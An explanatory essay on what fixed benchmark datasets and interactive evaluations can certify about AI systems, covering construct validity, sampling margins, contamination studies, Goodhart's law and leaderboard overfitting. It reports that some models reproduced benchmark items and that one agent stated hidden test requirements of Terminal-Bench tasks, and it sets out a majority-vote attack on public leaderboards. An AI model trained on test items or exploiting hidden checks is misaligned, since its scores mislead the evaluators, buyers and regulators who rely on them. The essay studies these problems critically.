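# Fixed Benchmark Datasets and Interactive Evaluators: What Each Can Certify About an AI System

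## What is the difference between a fixed benchmark and an interactive evaluator?

A benchmark is a standard test given to many AI systems so that people can compare the results. Most benchmarks are lists of questions or tasks written before the test begins, and every system gets the same list. An interactive evaluator is a person or another program that asks the system a question, looks at the answer and decides what to ask next. Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems rely on both kinds of evaluation, but the two provide different evidence, so one may support a claim that the other cannot.

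*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is a scoring rule that summarizes many successes and failures in one number. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known example, MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Its test set has 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One high-school mathematics question reads "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" and has the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76 because both ends of the list count; a system that just subtracts gets 75. The reported score is the percentage of right answers, and random guessing scores about 25%.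 The next question is the same whether a system picks 75 or 76. A dataset like this, in which the system's answers cannot affect the questions, is a passive dataset.

An interactive evaluator chooses or constructs the next test based on what the system has just done. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. The question about winter would have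 had little point on a list written beforehand, because the examiner asks it in response to the machine's objection about scansion.

Turing's test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, also relied on a human questioner. Machine learning later settled on shared datasets, especially after DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted a scheme of public training data and unseen test data in the late 1980s (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). Such tests were cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they put every system under the same conditions. Until then, language technology researchers had shown off demonstrations that onlookers judged by eye, according to veterans quoted in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023).

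### What a score is supposed to show

As Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, people generally care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how well it answers one particular set of questions, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children. The ability or property that a test is meant to measure is called the construct. A score of 80% on an arithmetic test is an observation, and inferring from it that the system is good at arithmetic, which is a claim about a construct, takes an argument.

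Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace the steps from construct to score in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A weakness at any step undermines the conclusion drawn from the score. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that competitors sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a system handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Some papers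 met this standard just by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow from the theory of psychological testing, treat validity as a property of the inferences drawn from a score, not of the test itself. On this view, calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for. MMLU scores might be good evidence that one system knows more law than another but poor evidence that either could advise a client.

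Certifying something about a system means supporting a stated claim about it well enough to base a decision on that claim. Some of these decisions are legal ones. As *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities and relies on evaluation to establish which models have them.

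Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes a score that gives builders a direction from a score that serves outside decision-makers as a certificate. A team training a model wants to know whether this week's version beats last week's, so it can use scores that are ten points too high, provided the error is about the same for both versions. A hospital deciding whether to use the model with patients needs the score itself to be accurate. Evaluators of social and educational programmes have made this distinction since 1967, when Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, which helps improve something still in development, from summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished product works.

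The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A team that misreads a direction usually loses a training cycle, whereas a wrong certificate exposes people who had no part in the measurement to an unready system. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing itself. Koyejo argues that regulators often cannot, and that developers optimise for whatever threshold the rule contains, which tends to make the threshold a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). On this account, the typical failure is that people use a number produced for builders to decide whether a system is safe or ready, without collecting the further evidence that the new use requires. Certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo thinks there is still no general one for the open-ended abilities of AI systems.

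### Four properties that go by the name "interactive"

Critics of fixed datasets often recommend interactive evaluation instead, but the word runs together four properties that a test can have separately.

Freshness means that neither the system nor its developers could have known the items beforehand. Freedom of construction means that the examiner may use any probe, including one made up on the spot. Adaptivity means that the examiner chooses later probes based on earlier answers. A test has consequences when the system's actions change the task, so that if the system deletes a file, the file is gone the next time it looks.

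Four familiar kinds of test combine these properties in different ways.

| Kind of test | Freshness | Freedom to construct any probe | Adaptivity | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Yes, while the secret holds | No | No | No |
| Adaptive test from an item bank | Only if the bank is secret | No | Yes | No |
| Human interrogator | Possible, not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | Only if the interrogator also plays a part in the task |
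| Software environment | Only if its tasks are new | No | No | Yes |

A secret test set is still a passive dataset, but its owner keeps it private. Secrecy does not guarantee that the questions are new to the system being tested. Students collected the MMLU questions from freely available online sources, including practice papers for professional examinations, so a system trained on the same websites would already have seen the questions even if the finished list had been kept secret.

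An adaptive test that uses an item bank asks a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, but every question still comes from the bank. A human interrogator can make up new questions, for example to follow up on an odd remark. Interrogators don't have to use that freedom, though, and if they fall back on famous riddles, their questions are neither new nor based on what the system has said.

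Software environments are the easiest case to misclassify. Suppose an agent, a system that acts by using tools, has to book a flight on a mock website. Each click changes what the agent sees next, and a wrong click may make it miss the cheap fare. But the website follows its own rules, and nobody chooses the next obstacle based on the agent's mistakes. The same starting situation may also have been public for years.

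Suppose a system does well on a public test and badly under questioning. The examiner's follow-ups may have exposed a real gap in its understanding, or the questions may simply have been new to it. The difference matters because, if the questions only needed to be new, a secret list would have revealed the weakness at lower cost and with less argument about whether the examiner was fair.

### The evaluator and the task

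An active evaluator is a kind of examiner, while an interactive task is one in which what the system encounters next depends on what it has done, no matter who does the scoring. An evaluation can have either one without the other.

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an interactive task with no active evaluator. They wanted an alternative to fixed datasets such as MMLU and GSM8K, which they regard as increasingly saturated and prone to contamination, meaning that test items appear in a system's training data. One of their tests consists of 46 short, seemingly paradoxical stories, each with a hidden explanation. The system has 20 rounds to work out the explanation by asking a judge yes-or-no questions, which the judge can answer only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The exchange is necessary, since six language models solved none of the puzzles when they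 had to answer from the story alone. But the system under test asks all the questions, and the judge, another language model, replies according to preset rules and never chooses questions to find the system's weaknesses.

An adaptive examination from an item bank is the reverse case, with an active evaluator but no interactive task. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) describes a freer automated examiner, in which one language model interviews another by modifying questions, giving feedback on the answers and generating follow-up questions. The feedback makes the task slightly interactive, since the interviewed model can use it in its next attempt. A tester who watched an agent work through a mailbox, then sent it a trickier message aimed at a habit the tester had noticed, would fully combine an active evaluator with an interactive task.

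*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of interactive evaluation. It treats any evaluation as a mapping *E*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the evidence the evaluator admits and *Y* is the resulting judgments, such as scores or pass/fail decisions. In a conventional benchmark *X* consists of final answers, whereas in an interactive evaluation it consists of trajectories, which are full records of actions, replies and changes of state, and *Y* consists of judgments about the whole system's performance. The interaction must also be consequential, which requires three things. The system must act in a loop with something outside itself, such as a tool, a user or another agent; what it encounters next must depend at least partly on its earlier behaviour; and that dependence must matter to the judgment.

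A scripted dialogue is sequential but not interactive, because its later turns are fixed in advance. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, in this category because the second question is the same whatever the system said to the first. The paper also defines the contrast formally. In a static dialogue test, the data are fixed pairs of a conversation history and a target reply. In an interactive test, the next input is drawn from a distribution *P*(*q*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ), which depends on both the history *h*ₜ and the system's latest reply *r*ₜ.

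Xuan and colleagues also do not count tool calls as interaction when they are only hidden computation, as when a system uses a calculator to reach an answer and nothing else changes. A system's own step-by-step reasoning does not count either, because no outside party reacts to it. Refreshing a benchmark's questions every month does not make it interactive, and neither does running a submitted program to check that it works. But a single tool call can count if its result changes what the system has to deal with next.

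This definition distinguishes a long test from an interactive one. It is less useful for distinguishing an evaluator from a task, because it covers only whether later inputs depend on earlier behaviour, not why. An examiner who picks a harder question and a website that loads the next page could both satisfy it, though only the examiner is looking for faults. Burden and colleagues instead reserve "interactive" for tests that a human guides in real time. They class a test as fixed if its starting inputs are fixed, even when the agent's decisions change everything that follows. The flight-booking website is therefore a fixed test under their definition, but a standard interactive one for Xuan and colleagues.

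Most interactive benchmarks also have a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models, using a language model to label their designs. Wang checked a sample for eligibility but did not check the accuracy of the design labels. The share with interactive set-ups rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. The share with a fixed collection stayed at about 95% throughout, and in 2026 roughly nine in ten of the interactive benchmarks had one. Asuka-Bench, one of Wang's examples, gives every system the same 50 web-development tasks and lets each system revise its code after feedback from a test in the browser.

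## What does a score on a fixed dataset establish, and under what assumptions?

Claims about AI systems often begin with a score on a fixed dataset. Suppose a system solves 900 of 1,000 arithmetic word problems, and a school is deciding whether to let pupils use it for homework help. The school has to infer from these answers how the system would do on similar problems, then how skilled it is at arithmetic, and then how it will do with real pupils. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this kind of reasoning as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurements *M* support an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. They divide the reasoning into smaller inferences, each with its own assumptions.

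| Inference | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would score about the same on further items of the same kind | The system is independent of the items; the items are independent random draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of the same ability | Performance holds up across related tasks, data and scoring rules |
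| Conceptualization | The score reflects the ability itself | The task, the items and the metric capture what people mean by the ability |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond what the test measured. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also solve the linear algebra exercises in a textbook. This is a claim about a criterion, something people can measure directly, in this case by giving the system the exercises. One might also conclude that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. This is a claim about a construct,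 mathematical reasoning, and Olympiad problems cover only part of what people mean by that term. On this account, a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning can still support narrower claims.

### From these items to others like them

Statistics can settle how well the 1,000 problems represent others like them, provided that someone drew them independently and at random from a large population of problems. Let *p* be the share of that population that the system would solve, and *p̂* the share that it solved in the sample, here 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, limits the chance of an error of size *ε* or more in a sample of *n* problems:

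P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*), which is 0.043 for 1,000 problems. So, with 95% confidence, the system would solve between 85.7% and 94.3% of the population. This margin is conservative because it holds for any value of *p*. The usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.9 points, because it accounts for scores near 90% varying less from sample to sample than scores near 50%. Both margins are proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving them takes four times as many problems.

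This certificate requires no theory of arithmetic or knowledge of how the system works. But it covers only average performance on that population of problems, and it holds only if the system is independent of the sample. Training on the problems breaks that independence, and repeatedly using one test set to choose between versions can weaken it.

The population is often hard to identify. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. If someone collects 1,000 problems from a few convenient websites, the margin of 1.9 points applies at best to problems from similar websites, which may differ from the problems the school's pupils bring home.

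A single percentage can also refer to two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The best estimate of both may be 90%, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to it. The remaining uncertainty arises because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs.

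The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*) is therefore valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* (2026) explains. Two systems can differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population of questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a regression that estimates both each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. In Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

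### Has the system already seen the items?

Contamination breaks the independence assumption, and a larger sample cannot fix this. *CoEval* (2026) describes a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, that was trained to memorize 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini, a far stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

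Researchers can look for accidental contamination by writing new items to match the old ones and comparing the scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A lower score on the new problems could just mean that they are harder, so the researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also paid people for picking out the one new problem from a group of five. Participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

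Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorized it. But even these models had not simply memorized the answers. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved over half of the new problems.

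*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each, which made 50 sets of 100 problems. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and the drop from the original problems was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much a model's score varied between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. This variation is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than the drop is, because much of it could be chance. If a system has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is four points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points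 apart.

Scores can also drop on new items for reasons other than contamination. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, by repeating the original procedure for collecting images. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If years of tuning to the old images had caused it, it should have grown, or at least not shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two collections of images.

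A lower score on reworded questions also doesn't establish that a model had seen the originals. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 MMLU questions when indirect references replaced the original wording, and 19.8 points in law and in ethics. But indirect wording could be harder to follow even for a system that had never seen the original questions.

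Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, subtracted the drop that rewording causes in an uncontaminated model from the drop in the model being tested. The correction is large on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a scenario, where uncontaminated models lost about 21 points from rewording alone. Xiao and Cheng then checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. After the correction, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no advantage.

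Among 47 public models from 2023 and 2024, the rankings on reworded and original items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With entirely new items, the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.972. Contamination that all models share raises their scores together without changing their order, but the order changes when some models are much more contaminated than others.

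By late 2026, contamination varied widely among some newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The experimenters gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other test items it reproduced word for word with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%. When the experimenters marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average across the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Tencent's lost 1.3. This adjustment can understate a model's ability, since the model may be able to solve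 a problem it also remembers. But a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the test.

The same paper reports signs of contamination in agents. One experiment used tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose makers, according to Epoch AI, wrote the tasks from scratch to limit contamination. When the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks were changed, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, though the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

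The results of another experiment are harder to explain away. A task in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, calls for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges that the task's hidden tests check. The model could have guessed them, since choral ranges are fairly standard, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that an automatic judge found hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

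Using new, secret test items can restore the independence that the sampling margin requires. Zhang and colleagues at first kept GSM1k private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### From the items to the ability

A test can measure the wrong thing even when its questions are a fresh random sample. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with paired sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The system has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "large". The designers wanted questions that nobody could answer from word associations, but some can be answered that way. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and someone has to get "it" repaired.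 Ananya explains in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a system can choose the roof without understanding what happened.

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by making the sentences nonsensical. For example, they deleted the trophy and the suitcase, which left "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the language model RoBERTa choose between the two anyway. RoBERTa chose correctly on 60.7% of such sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the last part of each sentence, such as "because it is too large", it chose correctly on 64.9%. It scored 89.7% on the original sentences, but some of that success must have come from cues other than the reasoning the designers meant to test. Testing more sentences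 of the original kind would have made the score more precise without separating reasoning from shortcuts.

Test makers can reduce the problem. Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when the model got both sentences in a pair right, which lowered its score on the originals to 79.4%. They also tested the model on nonsense versions of sentences from WinoGrande, a later dataset whose makers had filtered out many of the associations. It scored about 53%, close to guessing.

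Benchmark items are often only weakly linked to the abilities they are meant to measure, according to the review by Bean and colleagues. The reviewers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for titles or abstracts that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed the matches to 522 papers, and 29 experts read those and accepted 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. In 61.2%, the ability combined several others, so a single score could hide a weakness in one of them. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These counts are somewhat noisy because they depend on judgment. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

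In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful of it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about what would justify the larger claim. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours the account proposed by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs. A reasoning benchmark would need a theory that predicts, for example, which other abilities should accompany reasoning, and evidence that the scores follow that pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka think such a theory can help support a claim based on a score,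 but warn that it will be hard to find. Nobody knows whether what happens inside a language model is comparable to human cognition, so psychologists' theories of human abilities may not apply to models.

### From the ability to its use

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source software, and an automated grader tests whether a system's code fixes them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, would accept the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage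 points below the automated grader's pass rate, and that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed. Some of the rejected fixes were poorly written, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim that the models lacked the ability. The gap still matters to a manager who takes a score of 60% to mean that the system will resolve 60% of reported issues.

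Adding a workplace study to a benchmark result does not necessarily show that the benchmark predicts performance at work. Suppose a model does well on legal questions when given the relevant texts, and a law firm finds that its lawyers write good memos with a research tool built on the model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that both findings can be sound without the first supporting the second. The tool also has to search for its sources, and the lawyers correct its mistakes, so the benchmark result may have nothing to do with the quality of the memos. Evidence that justifies two inferences separately need not justify combining them. To combine them, the studies have to match in the system, the kind of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or there has to be evidence that the differences don't matter.

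Reynolds gives a real case in which that evidence was missing. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up their sources. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries. By the same reasoning, the school might do better to run a trial with its own pupils. The trial would then replace the arithmetic score as evidence rather than build on it.

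### What a shared list makes possible

Giving every system the same items makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose system A solves 900 of the 1,000 problems and system B solves 880. If each had taken a different random sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error on the two-point difference would be about 2.7 points, so the difference could easily be luck. But suppose both took the same problems, and A alone solved 30 of them and B alone solved 10. Their results then differ on only 40 problems, and the margin falls to about 1.2 points. This is good evidence that A is better on this kind of problem, and it requires no extra testing.

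Rankings also tend to stay the same under changes that alter scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of 16 image-recognition models in which the ranking on ImageNet was almost the same on other image datasets. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues say that changes to training that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks.

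A fixed list also lets outsiders audit the test. Elazar and colleagues could find the shortcuts in the Winograd sentences because they had the sentences, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the nonsense versions. Statistical analysis can also flag suspect questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Different questions may be difficult for humans and for models, or the labels may be wrong. Researchers can investigate which by going back to the same questions.

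## What happens to a score when developers optimise for it?

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For instance, if a central bank tries to steer the economy by a pattern in borrowing, banks and borrowers may change their behaviour, and the pattern may disappear. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

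The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a parallel law about social statistics. The more people base decisions on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In 1976 he applied this to schools, arguing that achievement tests can be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but lose their value when high scores become the goal of teaching.

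AI developers can optimise for a benchmark score by releasing whichever of several versions scores highest, adjusting a system after each test, or training it on similar questions. These methods aren't necessarily dishonest, but they can raise the score more than they improve the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation weakens the link between a goal and the measure that stands in for it.

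The regressional variant occurs because every test has some error. A developer who releases the highest-scoring version is selecting partly for ability and partly for errors that happened to favour that version.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer. If longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores for length after the extra words have stopped helping. The paper's experiments used a second model's ratings as a stand-in for the true quality of answers. Optimising for the first model's score raised those ratings at first, then lowered them. A benchmark graded by a model could have the same weakness.

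Causal failures occur when someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on one test then predict scores on another less well, because part of what they had in common was skill at taking tests. Similarly, a developer could teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format, which would raise its score without adding to its knowledge.

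In the adversarial variant, someone exploits the measure to pursue a different goal. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who wants sales and knows that buyers compare scores has a similar reason to train on the test items. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the closest to Campbell's law.

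### How much of a high score is luck?

Under simple assumptions, the regressional effect can be calculated. Let a system's score be the sum of its ability and some noise, where the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Choose units in which ability has a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of *s*. The expected ability of a system with score *u* is then:

E[ability | score = *u*] = *u* / (1 + *s*)

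This is the regression line for predicting ability from the score. Its slope is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is 1 because the noise is independent, and the variance is 1 + *s*. For normal variables, the line gives the exact expected ability. If *s* is 0.25, a system that scores two units above average has an expected ability 1.6 units above average, and the other 0.4 is luck.

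If this is the only effect, expected ability still rises with the score, so a developer should choose the top scorer but discount its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this property to rule out normally distributed noise as the whole explanation for its results, because true quality eventually fell in its experiments.

Other kinds of noise can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). When the tail is long, optimising for the measure can harm the goal. Suppose a bug in an automatic grader gives full marks to one program in a thousand, regardless of quality, and very few programs earn full marks on merit. A developer who picks the top scorer from 50 programs will probably get a good one, but a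 developer who picks from 5,000 will probably get an average one, because about five programs will have triggered the bug.

Choosing the top-scoring variant of a system can inflate the reported score even when all the variants are equally able. If a developer has 20 variants that would each solve 90% of all questions of a certain kind, and tests them on 400 such questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should score about 2.8 points too high. The developer would report 92.8% for a system whose true rate is 90%. With 100 variants, the excess would be a little under 4 points.

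Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their errors are usually correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 1.4 points. Testing the winner once on 400 new questions would remove the expected excess, since luck on the old questions wouldn't affect the new score.

### Learning the answers from the scores

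Testing many systems widens the margin of error only moderately if developers choose all of them before seeing any results. For *k* such systems and *n* questions, the chance that at least one score is wrong by *ε* or more is at most 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*). On the 1,000 arithmetic problems discussed earlier, the 95% margin rises from 4.3 points for one system to 7.3 points for 1,000 systems at once.

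Developers usually test a system, look at the score, change something and test again. Each new system then depends on earlier scores, and therefore on the test questions, even if the developer has never seen the answers. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set, and the formula above doesn't cover it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far adaptive reuse can go. They studied competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Competitors submit answers for a set of test items, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on some of those items. The organisers use the rest for the final ranking. If each answer is yes or no, an attacker can climb the public leaderboard in three steps:

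1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose an attacker submits random answers to 4,000 two-choice items on a public leaderboard and keeps the lists that score above 50%. The kept lists will average about 50.6%. If the attacker submits 500 lists, about 250 will be kept, and a majority vote among them will be right on about 58% of those items. The score rises because the attacker has learned about those 4,000 answers, without learning anything about the underlying problem. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, which had 12,000 items in all, the final submission did no better than chance on the 8,000 that the leaderboard did not use. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if they are rounded to more than about 1.6 points in this case.

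Ordinary analysis can have the same result without any attempt to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which are set aside for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, which seems a sensible precaution, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

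### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a competitor a new score only if the submission beats that competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a competitor can get only about 100 new scores however many submissions they make, which limits what they can learn about the answers. The Ladder's error bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions *k*, roughly as (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows as √(*k*/*n*).

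The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, works on a similar principle. The analyst tries out ideas on the training data and uses an algorithm to check each result against the holdout set. If the two results are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops responding. An analyst whose ideas rarely overfit, meaning they rarely fit the training data much better than new data, can therefore check an enormous number of results. In the simulation with random labels, this method prevented the false result.

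These protections have limits. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), competitors can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. The paper also reports that guaranteeing an error of no more than one point takes about a million test items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority-vote attack that works on the standard Ladder, and reports that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralises it.

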